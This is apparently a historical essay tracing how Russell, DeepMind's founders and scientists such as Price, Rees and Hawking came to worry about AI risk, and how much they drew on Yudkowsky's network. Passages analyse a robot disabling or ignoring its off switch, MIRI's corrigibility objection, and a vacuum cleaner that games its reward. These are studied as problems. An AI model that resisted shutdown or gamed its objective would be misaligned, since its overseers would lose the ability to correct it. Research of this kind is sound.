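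Two other links are weaker. Nick Hay, one of Russell's doctoral students, had reportedly worked with the Singularity Institute. The Org's *Nick Hay* confirms that he took his doctorate under Russell and that he cares about safe AI, but does not mention the institute. Hay researched how a machine should decide which computations are worth doing, a subject Russell had studied for decades, so we know more about what Hay learned from Russell than about what Russell learned from Hay. Norvig reportedly spoke at a Singularity Summit. If he did, he belongs to the broad network, but that would not show what he told Russell.

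Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, reported that the Future of Life Institute had recommended a grant of $342,727 for Russell's work on giving machines the right values. In the summer of 2016 Open Philanthropy gave him over $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Four years later the centre had nine faculty investigators and about 25 doctoral students, and still relied mainly on gifts. These later grants put Russell inside the middle boundary, but they can't explain a conviction he already held by 2013. In early 2014 he had expected to seek funding differently. He wanted about a dozen researchers to spend a week or two devising a technical framework, publish results over a few years, and then apply to government agencies.

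By the time Russell told his story in full, he had a reason to play down the network's influence. In *Progress Report*, an account of the centre's first four years, Russell (2020) wrote that the centre's approach had to become normal in AI and not stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". AI researchers are easier to persuade that a worry belongs to them if it goes back to Turing and Wiener. Russell still acknowledged his debts, crediting Omohundro in his book with the argument about self-protecting machines.

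### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's own contribution was a proposed solution, which began with work on simulated insects in 1997. He and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to earn as much reward as it can. But they did not know what reward a fly or a cockroach is trying to earn. Walking down an uneven road to the supermarket, Russell noticed how the slope and bumps changed his step, and realised that they should instead work out the reward from the behaviour, which they already had.

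He called this inverse reinforcement learning. He later found that economists had studied a similar problem since the late 1970s under another name, so the idea was a multiple discovery of the kind Merton described. The work had nothing to do with the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, or with any fear of superintelligence.

Russell apparently had the idea of applying something like it to AI as a whole on the Paris Metro, while listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that the purpose of AI should be to improve human experience, but that an AI does not know what good human experience is. De Quetteville's interview for the *Daily Telegraph*, *Will AI rule the world?*, dated this to "nearly 10 years ago". The interview was written after Russell's 2019 book, which suggests 2010 or a little later. However, according to the book, Russell was living in Paris in the spring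 of 2014, which would fit a later date better. On either date, he had already read Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

Russell objected to what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. Russell proposed three principles to replace it:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
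3. It learns about them from human behaviour.

In a note to the book, Russell said that Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for a superintelligence that works out what people collectively want had the same "general flavor" as the first principle. The emphasis on uncertainty was much more Russell's own. Since the 1980s, AI researchers had built machines that were uncertain about the world, but nearly all the researchers assumed the machine knew its objective perfectly. Russell named the exceptions, who worked on ways to find out people's preferences.

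Russell called his first worked example "the paperclip game", which suggests he had read about the paperclip-maximizer thought experiment. Harriet, a human, values a paperclip at p dollars and a staple at 1 − p. Robbie, her robot, doesn't know p. Harriet makes two items while he watches, and he then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. On her own, she would make two staples whenever p was below 0.5. But suppose Robbie responds to two staples by making 90 more, and to one of each by making 50 of each. Making two staples then produces a total value of 92(1 − p) dollars, while making one of each produces 51 dollars, so two staples are better only if p is below about 0.446.

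If Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents, she makes one of each, although two staples would be worth slightly more by themselves. Robbie learns that she is nearly indifferent between the two and makes 50 of each. He never finds out exactly what she wants, but he learns enough to do what she would want him to do.

### Why an uncertain machine accepts the off switch

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues published a model of a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch.

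In Russell's version for general readers, Robbie is thinking of booking Harriet into an expensive hotel. He doesn't know how much she would like it. As far as he can tell, its value to her, after the price, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. He has three choices:

| What Robbie does | Expected value to Harriet |
|---|---|
| Books the hotel at once | (−40 + 60) / 2 = 10 |
| Switches himself off | 0 |
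| Explains the plan and lets Harriet switch him off | (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 30) = 18 |

If Robbie waits, Harriet switches him off if she would hate the hotel, which has a 40 per cent chance and counts as 0. If she would like it, which has a 60 per cent chance, she lets him go ahead, and the booking is worth between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. Waiting is worth 8 more than booking at once, because it avoids a 40 per cent chance of a bad booking with an average loss of 20.

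Robbie leaves the switch alone because he wants what Harriet wants and learns from her decision, so he does not need a rule against touching it. If he were certain that the hotel was worth 10 to her, he would expect to get 10 whether he waited or not, so he would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

The result depends on how well Harriet knows what she wants. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the hotel is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e, which is more than 10 only if e is below about 31 per cent. Above that, Robbie does better to ignore her. Russell accepted this and thought it was right in some cases, such as a driverless car that won't let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the motorway. But it also means that a machine may not obey people who are trying to stop it if it estimates that they are often wrong.

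### MIRI's objection

People at MIRI had worked on the same problem under the name corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people correct it or shut it down. They objected that Robbie defers to Harriet only while he has something to learn from her. Once he has learned all he can, he gets no new information when she reaches for the switch, and he has no more reason to obey her than a robot with a fixed objective has.

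Russell agreed that Robbie would stop deferring, and considered two cases. In the harmless case, Robbie starts by giving some probability to Harriet's true preferences. As he becomes more certain, he also becomes more accurate, until he does exactly what she would have done and she never wants to switch him off.

In the other case, Robbie ruled out Harriet's real preferences at the start. If he is sure that she values a paperclip between 25 and 75 cents, and the true value is 12 cents, he will end up certain that it is 25 cents. Likewise, if he has wrongly concluded that the hotel is worth between 5 and 15 to her, he sees no gain in asking her, even if she would pay 20 to avoid it.

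Russell proposed that a machine should never rule out a preference that is logically possible. He admitted that this is difficult. A machine that knows people care about sea level and rainfall, but has never considered that they care about the colour of the sky, might turn the sky orange to improve the climate slightly. It would need to allow for an unlimited number of things it had not thought of, and he knew of no working machine that did. In its 2020 report, the centre conceded the point and called the off-switch result a partial solution.

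His reply answers the objection for an ideal machine but not for one that anyone can build. Engineers would have to get the machine's initial beliefs right, and if they failed, it might resist attempts to correct those beliefs. This is close to the problem of specifying human values correctly, which he had hoped to avoid. The approach still gives an imperfect machine a reason to accept correction as long as it is unsure.

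The off-switch work also shows how mixed Russell's sources had become. The centre's report credited Nate Soares and his co-authors, who worked with MIRI, with defining the problem. The answer came from game theory and Russell's research on learning rewards, and MIRI disputed that answer.

### What Russell believed, and when

The dates are the earliest for which there is good evidence, and he may have held some of the claims sooner.

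| Claim | Date and evidence | Known contact with the network by then |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may exceed human intelligence | 1995, from the textbook's closing section | None |
| People could lose control of them | 1994, as an open question, from his 2017 talk | None |
| This could end humanity | 2009, as a possibility, from the third edition; a firm concern by 2013, from his book | Had read Yudkowsky and Omohundro by 2009; on a panel with Sandberg in 2013 |
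| There is a specific reason to expect it | 2009, from the third edition: wrong objectives and unintended learning | Had read Yudkowsky and Omohundro |
| Research that starts now could help | February 2014, from GiveWell's notes | Adviser to the centre Tallinn co-founded; very probably knew Bostrom's paperclip argument |

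## DeepMind's founders: three people with different routes

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had already spent three years trying to build superhuman AI at DeepMind when Russell decided in 2013 that it might be humanity's most important question. They sold the company to Google in 2014, and some of the conditions of the sale concerned safety. Torres claims that two of the founders already had a long history around the network. This is true of Legg, but the evidence for Hassabis is much weaker. Suleyman came from charity work and local politics.

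### Legg's reading and his first AI job

In 2023 Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. The book came out in 1999, so he must have read it between then and 2003. He has kept to the 2028 date ever since, including in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

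Joy had found an argument about loss of control in the same book, so Legg could have come across it there independently of Yudkowsky. But Legg credited Kurzweil only with the forecast, and he was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier.

Legg had a more direct route to Yudkowsky's ideas through Ben Goertzel, his boss at Webmind, an AI company that closed in 2001. Around the time Legg worked there, Goertzel and Yudkowsky were arguing about how to make a self-improving AI safe. In an email to the extropians' list, apparently from October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that the two had been trading comments about Friendly AI on SL4. Goertzel expected an AI to grow more intelligent slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that it would probably happen very fast, or at least that designers should prepare for that. Nobody knows how much of this argument reached Webmind's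 staff.

In 2002 Legg also suggested to Goertzel the name "artificial general intelligence" for what they wanted to build, and the two of them made the term popular. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, and Legg came up with it independently. If so, when two people use the same phrase made of three ordinary words, that is weak evidence that one got it from the other.

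Legg started a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003. By September 2006 he knew Yudkowsky's project well enough to criticize it in a blog post, "Unprovability of Friendly AI", where he argued that nobody could prove a very powerful AI to be Friendly.

### What Legg's thesis said about danger

The thesis that Legg (2008) finished that June, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is about AIXI, a theoretical agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined in the late 1990s. Wherever any general agent can learn to act as well as possible, AIXI can too. It needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but Legg used the same theory to define intelligence:

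Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. A perfect result adds 1/8 to the agent's score in an environment with a 3-bit description, and 1/1,024 in one with a 10-bit description.

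An agent's score under Legg's definition of intelligence doesn't depend on what its rewards are for. An agent rewarded for making paperclips can score as high as one rewarded for curing diseases. The definition therefore fits the view, common in the network, that great intelligence need not come with good goals. But Legg introduced it to measure intelligence, and it doesn't prove that this view would hold for real machines.

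Legg left the implications for humanity to the last chapter, where he wrote that superintelligent machines were an almost taboo subject among researchers. He argued that the human brain is very unlikely to be the most intelligent thing possible. A brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. The wires on a microchip were 20 times thinner than nerve fibres and carried signals 4 million times faster. Legg accepted that these comparisons showed only that a more intelligent machine could exist, and that designing one might be beyond human ability.

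Legg argued that if such a machine would have immense consequences for humanity, even a small chance of building one in the foreseeable future was reason to start thinking seriously about it. Max More had compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, and Legg's has the same form. But the objection has less force against Legg because he was asking for some study, a much smaller demand than giving up whole technologies.

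He closed by writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert disaster. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject, quotes the phrase but attributes it to interviews he gave.

The Singularity Institute's Canadian affiliate gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his thesis. He had already written it, so the money can't explain what he believed, but the prize does show that people in the network had noticed him. The thesis mentions small conferences on the safety of powerful machine intelligence, which shows that he was aware of the network too.

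### Legg's disagreement with Yudkowsky

Around the same time, Legg questioned Yudkowsky's strategy in a comment on Overcoming Bias. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted to solve Friendliness completely before building a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky because anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design for the machine would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited for the solution was unlikely to be first.

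Yudkowsky replied that there was no point in getting there faster unless Legg knew that his plan led to a good outcome.

Yudkowsky is right if nobody else is close, because waiting then does little harm. But if several groups are close, a careful group that waits may have no influence on what happens. Legg's argument is incomplete, though, because being first helps only if the winner is safer than its rivals would have been, and a new competitor may make all of them hurry.

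Legg set out his fears more fully in a talk at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009, to about 50 people at a meeting of a transhumanist group. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described the last of its 43 slides. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s three things would be true:

- Desktop computers would perform a quadrillion operations per second (a petaflop).
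- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced a kind of layered neural network.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg expected that many groups would then be working on brain-like designs. Some would get promising results and be given time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops of the day. An almost human-level program might become superintelligent when moved to one of these machines, with unpredictable results. He expected that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

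In this scenario a research group only has to run the machine on a bigger computer, whereas in Good's and Yudkowsky's scenarios the machine has to redesign itself. The argument assumes that intelligence increases steeply with computing speed. Legg was unsure about this, and two years later he said that extra computing power might bring sharply diminishing returns. He was still not wholly independent of Yudkowsky, because he stated the problem using Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI".

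In 2011 Legg answered questions by email for LessWrong. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered germ a close second. He put the chance of badly built AI causing human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. He thought a team of people was more likely than the machine itself to make a human-level AI far more capable, after which the machine might start to improve itself.

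Legg still disagreed with Yudkowsky about what to do. He said nobody could make something safe without understanding what it was, and that abstract analysis would be shaky until researchers had a more concrete idea of how AGI would work. He wanted much more funding for the problem but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He thought that if the danger became widely accepted, large companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

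By then Legg was helping to run an AI company, which makes his answers more believable in one way, since a company would not normally advertise its product by calling it the century's greatest danger. On LessWrong, though, that claim would have pleased readers, and some of the network's donors were funding the company.

Legg's earliest firmly dated statement of concern is his thesis, which came out at least 18 months after his blog post on Friendly AI and about seven years after he left Goertzel's company. It therefore can't establish that he became worried independently. He may well have been worried since he read Kurzweil, but the only possible evidence for that is his own recollection. He clearly thought for himself about what to do, and he disagreed with Yudkowsky for most of the period for which his views are recorded.

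### Hassabis: chess, games and the brain

Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who finished school two years early and wrote the computer game *Theme Park* at 17, according to Edge's *Demis Hassabis*. After studying computer science at Cambridge, he founded a games company, Elixir Studios, and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. This background explains why he wanted to build a general intelligence and how he thought of doing it. He told the writer Martin Ford that games were only a training domain and that the aim was to build general algorithms that would work on real problems.

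None of it shows that Hassabis thought such a machine would be dangerous. Elon Musk later cited one of Elixir's games, *Evil Genius*, as proof that Hassabis was an evil genius, but the game was a comedy about running a villain's lair.

The fullest history of the company is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Legg first bonded in 2009 at a lecture Legg gave on the dangers of AI. TIME reports only that they met that year as researchers at University College London, which is compatible with Mallaby's account. The lecture may have been the Halloween talk, but Wood did not mention Hassabis, and Legg could have given a similar lecture at the university.

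If Mallaby is right, the first time Hassabis is known to have heard a case for worrying about superintelligence was at a lecture by Legg, who had been reading and arguing with Yudkowsky for at least three years. Hassabis may already have had the worry, which would explain why he and Legg got on. But there is no dated statement of it from him before 2009, and if it reached him from Yudkowsky through Legg, it would not be independent.

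Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so the book is good evidence of how Hassabis remembers events and weaker evidence of what he thought at the time. Mallaby does not portray him as a convert, and writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis identified with the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, a gifted boy trained on a space station to fight aliens. Hassabis imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre, much as the Manhattan Project had, to build a safe superintelligence.

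Mallaby calls this a "singleton" scenario, a term Bostrom had introduced for a world with a single decision-making power at the top. The word doesn't establish a link between Hassabis and the network, because it may be Mallaby's and not one that Hassabis used in 2009. Hassabis could have reached the idea from only a novel and a famous piece of wartime history.

Hassabis expressed a fear of extinction fairly early. According to several later accounts, Musk told him in 2012 that people could take refuge on Mars if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that a superintelligent machine could follow them there. By then he had worked with Legg for two years and had spoken at a Singularity Institute conference.

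### Suleyman: governance

Suleyman left Oxford without a degree, helped set up a telephone helpline for young British Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and then joined a consultancy that helped opposing groups negotiate. He was neither a programmer nor a neuroscientist. TIME describes him as a childhood friend of Hassabis and a "progressive activist". According to Mallaby, Hassabis recruited him with a pitch over a game of poker.

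Of the three founders, Suleyman pressed hardest for Google to accept a board that would oversee ethics and safety. He later also warned about more ordinary dangers, such as mass unemployment that would leave governments short of tax revenue. These worries are about who controls a powerful technology and who is harmed by it. Someone who had worked in public policy could easily reach them without any theory of superintelligence, and there is no sign that he took them from the network.

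There is also no sign that Suleyman worried about AI before he joined the company. From 2010 he worked every day with Legg, who used job interviews to talk about how soon AGI might arrive and what it might do, according to TIME. Anything Suleyman said about superintelligence after that is poor evidence that he became concerned independently, but his interest in governance appears to be his own.

### The 2010 Summit and Peter Thiel

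In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to a magazine report that the engineers' society SPE republished, he hesitated on stage before naming his ambition, "AGI". Under the broad boundary, he counts as a member of the network from that month because of the speech.

The founders needed an investor who would take them seriously. Hassabis told a Stanford audience in 2026 that their plan had been to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. McDowell (2026) quotes him as saying that potential investors "were quite confused". Peter Thiel was a promising target because he was already a major donor to the Singularity Institute.

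Accounts of how the founders met Thiel credit different people. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), citing the *New York Times*, says Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house planning to talk about chess, which Thiel also played, instead of making a sales pitch. He told Thiel that a bishop and a knight have the same value but very different strengths, and that the best players understand the tension between them. Thiel was interested, and DeepMind got its first major investment.

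According to an earlier *New York Times* article, from 2021, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Hassabis and Legg at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding. Both stories may be true, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Hassabis could then have talked about chess. But they rest on memories from a decade or more later, and people may exaggerate their own part in a successful company's history.

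Whoever made the introduction, the network helped DeepMind a good deal. It gave Hassabis a place to speak and a rich listener, and Jaan Tallinn, another of the institute's donors, also invested. It is much harder to find any effect on the founders' beliefs. Legg had published his concerns two years before the party. Hassabis already wanted to build AGI when he met Legg, a year before the party.

Thiel does not seem to have invested out of concern for safety either. In Mallaby's account, he liked DeepMind partly because almost nobody else would have backed it. By late 2012 he had decided the company was too expensive and too mainstream, and he put in no more money.

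Thiel's money affects how much weight the founders' later statements deserve. After 2010, DeepMind had a reason to sound worried about superintelligence because it depended on donors to the Singularity Institute. Legg's thesis and blog are better evidence because he wrote them before he needed investors.

### The conditions of the sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $400 million. According to *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Mallaby, the founders required that Google not use the technology for weapons and that an independent committee oversee the deployment of AGI. *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions only a promise to set up an "AI Ethics Board", which sounds weaker, because an ethics board might only give advice. The companies did not publish the contract, so it isn't clear how much power the committee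 was supposed to have.

The conditions on weapons and on oversight of AGI belong to different debates. Someone could object to AI weapons, as Sharkey did, without expecting machines ever to become intelligent. Oversight of AGI makes sense only if someone might build it. An oversight committee might be meant to stop a company from misusing AGI, or to prevent a machine that nobody can control.

A condition of sale is better evidence of sincerity than an interview, because the seller might lose money by insisting on it. DeepMind's founders did turn down a higher offer from Facebook, but according to Mallaby, Hassabis rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company, and Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could promise enough computing power. So the conditions show that the founders cared about safety,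 but not that they gave up much for it.

In 2015 DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Both men later backed OpenAI, which set out to compete with DeepMind. Mallaby writes that they used what they had heard at the meeting to double-cross Hassabis. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work in one careful team, but that team's existence helped to produce a rival. This makes Yudkowsky's doubts about getting there faster look stronger, although Mallaby leans towards thinking a race would have happened anyway.

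Mallaby also acknowledges that Hassabis has since not fully kept the promise about military use. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward.

### What each founder believed, and when

The dates are again the earliest for which there is good evidence.

| Claim | Legg | Hassabis | Suleyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may exceed human intelligence | By 2003, from his own later account; in print in 2008 | 2010, as something to build | 2010, implied by his joining DeepMind |
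| People could lose control of them | 2009, from Wood's report of his talk | 2012, from later accounts | 2014, if the oversight committee was meant to prevent it |
| This could end humanity | 2011 | 2012, from later accounts | No early statement known |
| There is a specific reason to expect it | 2009: powerful programs would arrive before anyone knew how to make them safe | None known by 2014 | None known by 2014 |
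| Research that starts now could help | 2008 | Undated: he imagined a single team that would build AI safely | Unclear: he stressed oversight |
| Contact with the network | Through Goertzel from about 2000; wrote about Friendly AI in 2006 | Through Legg from 2009; spoke at the Summit in 2010 | Through Legg from 2010 |

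## Eminent scientists and new institutes, 2012 to 2015

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, few respected scientists talked publicly about losing control of AI. A year later, thousands of people had signed an open letter about keeping it safe. People who want to show that the concern reaches beyond the network often name five scholars who helped make it respectable: the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price, and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Some of them became interested in the subject at least partly through Jaan Tallinn, who had learned about it from Yudkowsky.

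### Tallinn and the taxi

Tallinn was one of the programmers who built Skype. In 2009 a lawsuit over the company kept him from his usual work there. He told Edge that he was looking for other important things to do when he started reading Yudkowsky. He was struck by the argument that powerful AI would not turn out well by default. In an interview at Effective Altruism Global (2018), he said the idea of a self-improving machine had persuaded him most. He thought Good had formulated it first, but he had read it in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He looked for bugs in the arguments, as he would in a program, and they seemed solid.

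Tallinn then met Yudkowsky, gave money, and introduced people in different organisations to one another. He also used his reputation to support the arguments. He told Edge that he started by "repackaging" them in his own words and then gave talks. A listener could therefore learn the whole case from him without hearing "Friendly AI" or Yudkowsky's name, which makes the line of influence hard to trace.

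In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) described sharing a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with such a practical career in software. His earlier work was on other subjects, such as the philosophy of time. The Berggruen Institute's short biography, *Huw Price*, also traces his interest in threats to human survival to this chance meeting.

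### What Price made of it

Price did not simply repeat what he had heard. He built his own case on three propositions:

1. Human intelligence has its present level and shape because of biological constraints and accidents. For example, the brain has to fit through a birth canal.
2. This intelligence explains why people dominate other species, and it has stayed much the same for thousands of years.
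3. Technology will probably let people get round the biological limits, either by altering their own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

Price argued that if that happens, something that has stayed fixed throughout recorded history will start to change, and he saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through in reasonable shape. Some critics thought machines could never get that far. Price asked them which step from a fish's abilities to a person's was possible for biology but not for a machine.

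Price's argument supports a weaker conclusion than Tallinn's. A lack of grounds for confidence is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely, and Price said he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. His argument also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. One of his examples probably did come from the network. He described a machine that makes IKEA furniture and takes over resources that people need to survive, which is the paperclip story with a different product, and he attributed the example to "people who worry about these things".

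### Rees before he met Tallinn

Price was on his way to a new job in Cambridge, where he already knew Rees. He thought he could be a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, which Rees had led.

Rees concluded independently of Tallinn that technology could be catastrophic. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He discussed machine intelligence in the book, but placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the visionary fringe. He was more afraid of biotechnology, and Price wrote in 2013 that Rees's work still focused mostly on it.

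Rees, then, was worried about human survival before any known contact with Tallinn, but he hadn't reached the network's view of AI. He had come across that view, or something like it, in writers the network also read, and he wasn't convinced that AI deserved first place among the risks. His later statements are harder to interpret because he sits in the House of Lords and, as Tallinn said in 2018, cleverly balanced the "craziness" of the message against how it would look.

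### The two institutes

Price, Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes the dangers of AI as the centre's main topic, but Price wrote that it would study any catastrophic risk that humanity's own technology posed to it. He mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. The notice for *Existential Risk*, a public lecture by Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014), also referred to technology in general. A scientist could therefore join the centre's advisory board without a strong opinion about AI.

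Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March, while Pueyo dates it to May. March seems more likely, because Tegmark and his co-authors mentioned the institute in an article that April.

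Tegmark had known people in the network for years. He and Bostrom published a short paper in *Nature* in 2005 on estimating the risk of a cosmic catastrophe, and he spoke at the 2011 Singularity Summit. It isn't clear who first interested him in AI, but he had several opportunities to hear the argument about AI risk before he founded the institute.

### Who wrote the 2014 article?

In April 2014 the *Huffington Post* published a warning by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, timed to the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine. The *Independent* ran much the same text under the title *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with only Hawking's name in the headline. The four wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact "on whether it can be controlled at all".

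None of the four signatories is known to have said who drafted the article, but its wording suggests that Russell and Tegmark probably wrote most of it, while Hawking and Wilczek contributed less or only agreed to sign. The article compares superintelligence to an alien civilisation that announces its arrival, as Russell had done in his Dulwich talk five months earlier. It also contains the observation that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. That sentence and much of what follows it reappear in a research paper that Russell and Tegmark wrote with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute. Another passage, about how particles might be organised to compute better than a brain, sounds more like the work of a physicist.

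By then, all four had ties to the network through the new institutes. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on CSER's advisory board, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's (2014) announcement of the article. Wilczek, Tegmark's colleague at MIT, was an adviser to the Future of Life Institute. A profile of Russell in *Science*, excerpted by the University of Kentucky, indicates that he joined CSER in 2014, the year after he became convinced of the problem's importance. There is no similar evidence on whether Hawking became concerned before he joined CSER.

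The four complained that little serious research was being done outside non-profit institutes such as CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The *Independent* listed their university posts, prizes and books, but not their links to two of these institutes, so readers could easily have taken the article for outside confirmation. The Future of Humanity Institute then publicised the article as an example of notable scientists citing its work.

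The article also doesn't explain why a more intelligent machine would do anything people didn't want, although it credits Good with the idea of repeated self-improvement. Hawking and Wilczek's signatures therefore don't show that they accepted, or had even considered, Bostrom's argument about badly chosen goals.

Hawking, unlike Wilczek, is known to have warned about AI earlier. In September 2001 he told the German magazine *Focus* that computers were improving so much faster than human minds that they might develop intelligence and take over, and he suggested genetic engineering to help people keep up. He gave much the same reason after he joined CSER's board, telling the BBC in December 2014 that people could not compete because biological evolution is slow. There is no sign that he got this reason from the network. Like Warwick's, it doesn't explain why a machine would want to take over.

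### The open letter of January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell drafted it and was the first to sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Elon Musk, the 37th to sign, gave the institute $10 million for research, and by the end of March about 300 groups had applied for a share.

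More than 8,000 people eventually signed, but that total is a poor guide to how many feared superintelligence. The main demand was that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and an engineer who worried only about driverless cars could agree with that. A signature is reasonable evidence that the signer thought research could help, but much weaker evidence for any of the other four claims.

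The letter was based on a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Part of it distinguishes building a system correctly from building the right system. Engineers may prove that a machine will meet certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. The machine can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are badly chosen. In an example from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to pick up as much dirt as possible, when it should have been told to keep the floor clean, so it keeps dumping its dirt on the floor and picking it up again.

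Russell and colleagues also argued that a more than negligible chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks was enough to justify some research, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. Legg had made much the same argument in his thesis.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" presented its work as a natural continuation of projects such as the panel on AI's long-term future that Horvitz had convened in 2008. The panel's members had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still recommended more research. The paper's references suggest more mixed origins. On near-term problems, it cited Human Rights Watch, Asaro, and Wallach and Allen, but nothing by Bostrom or MIRI. The part on the long term introduces 35 numbered references, including six MIRI reports, two papers that Yudkowsky co-wrote, two works by Bostrom, Omohundro's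 talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, and three works by Hibbard, who had once attacked MIRI.

Russell and colleagues cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the argument that a machine with a goal may resist being switched off, and a paper on corrigibility by Soares, Yudkowsky and two others for ways to design a machine that would not resist. They cited Russell's own work on inferring what people want from their behaviour for a different problem, giving machines the right values. These citations fit the history of Russell's ideas well, but a citation may also be a courtesy to people who commented on a draft, as Muehlhauser, Hibbard and Hassabis did.

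The institute's longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, acknowledges more of the network's contribution. It thanks MIRI for its technical agenda, Yudkowsky and Tallinn for help with the document, and Bostrom for his "excellent and seminal" book. By January 2015, the public call for research was therefore a joint product of the network and academic computer scientists.

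### Introducing an idea and judging it

Tallinn's prompting does not by itself make Price's opinion worthless. A mathematician who referees a proof did not discover it, and usually reads it only because an editor sent it. If she checks each step and finds no mistake, other people still have more reason to trust the proof. But if she approves it because she admires the author, they learn hardly anything from her approval. Similarly, someone who hears about AI risk through a go-between can still assess the argument for himself, and so could count as an independent judge of it, though not as an independent arrival.

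Several kinds of evidence would help to show whether he really judged it:

- He had published something relevant before the meeting, so that readers can see what changed.
- He gives reasons that the go-between did not give him, or can answer objections that the go-between never raised.
- He accepts some of the argument and rejects the rest. Somebody who defers to a friend's reputation will more often take over the whole view, including how likely the disaster is.
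- His confidence changes when somebody finds a flaw in the argument, and not when the friend changes his mind.

Price does fairly well on the second and third of these, since he had his own argument and reached a milder conclusion. Rees had written a book and ordered his priorities differently. Tegmark later wrote technical papers on the subject, which takes more thought than adding a signature, although one of them has Yudkowsky's phrase "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The only evidence for Wilczek is an article he wrote with three co-authors, which could reflect careful thought or a favour to a colleague.

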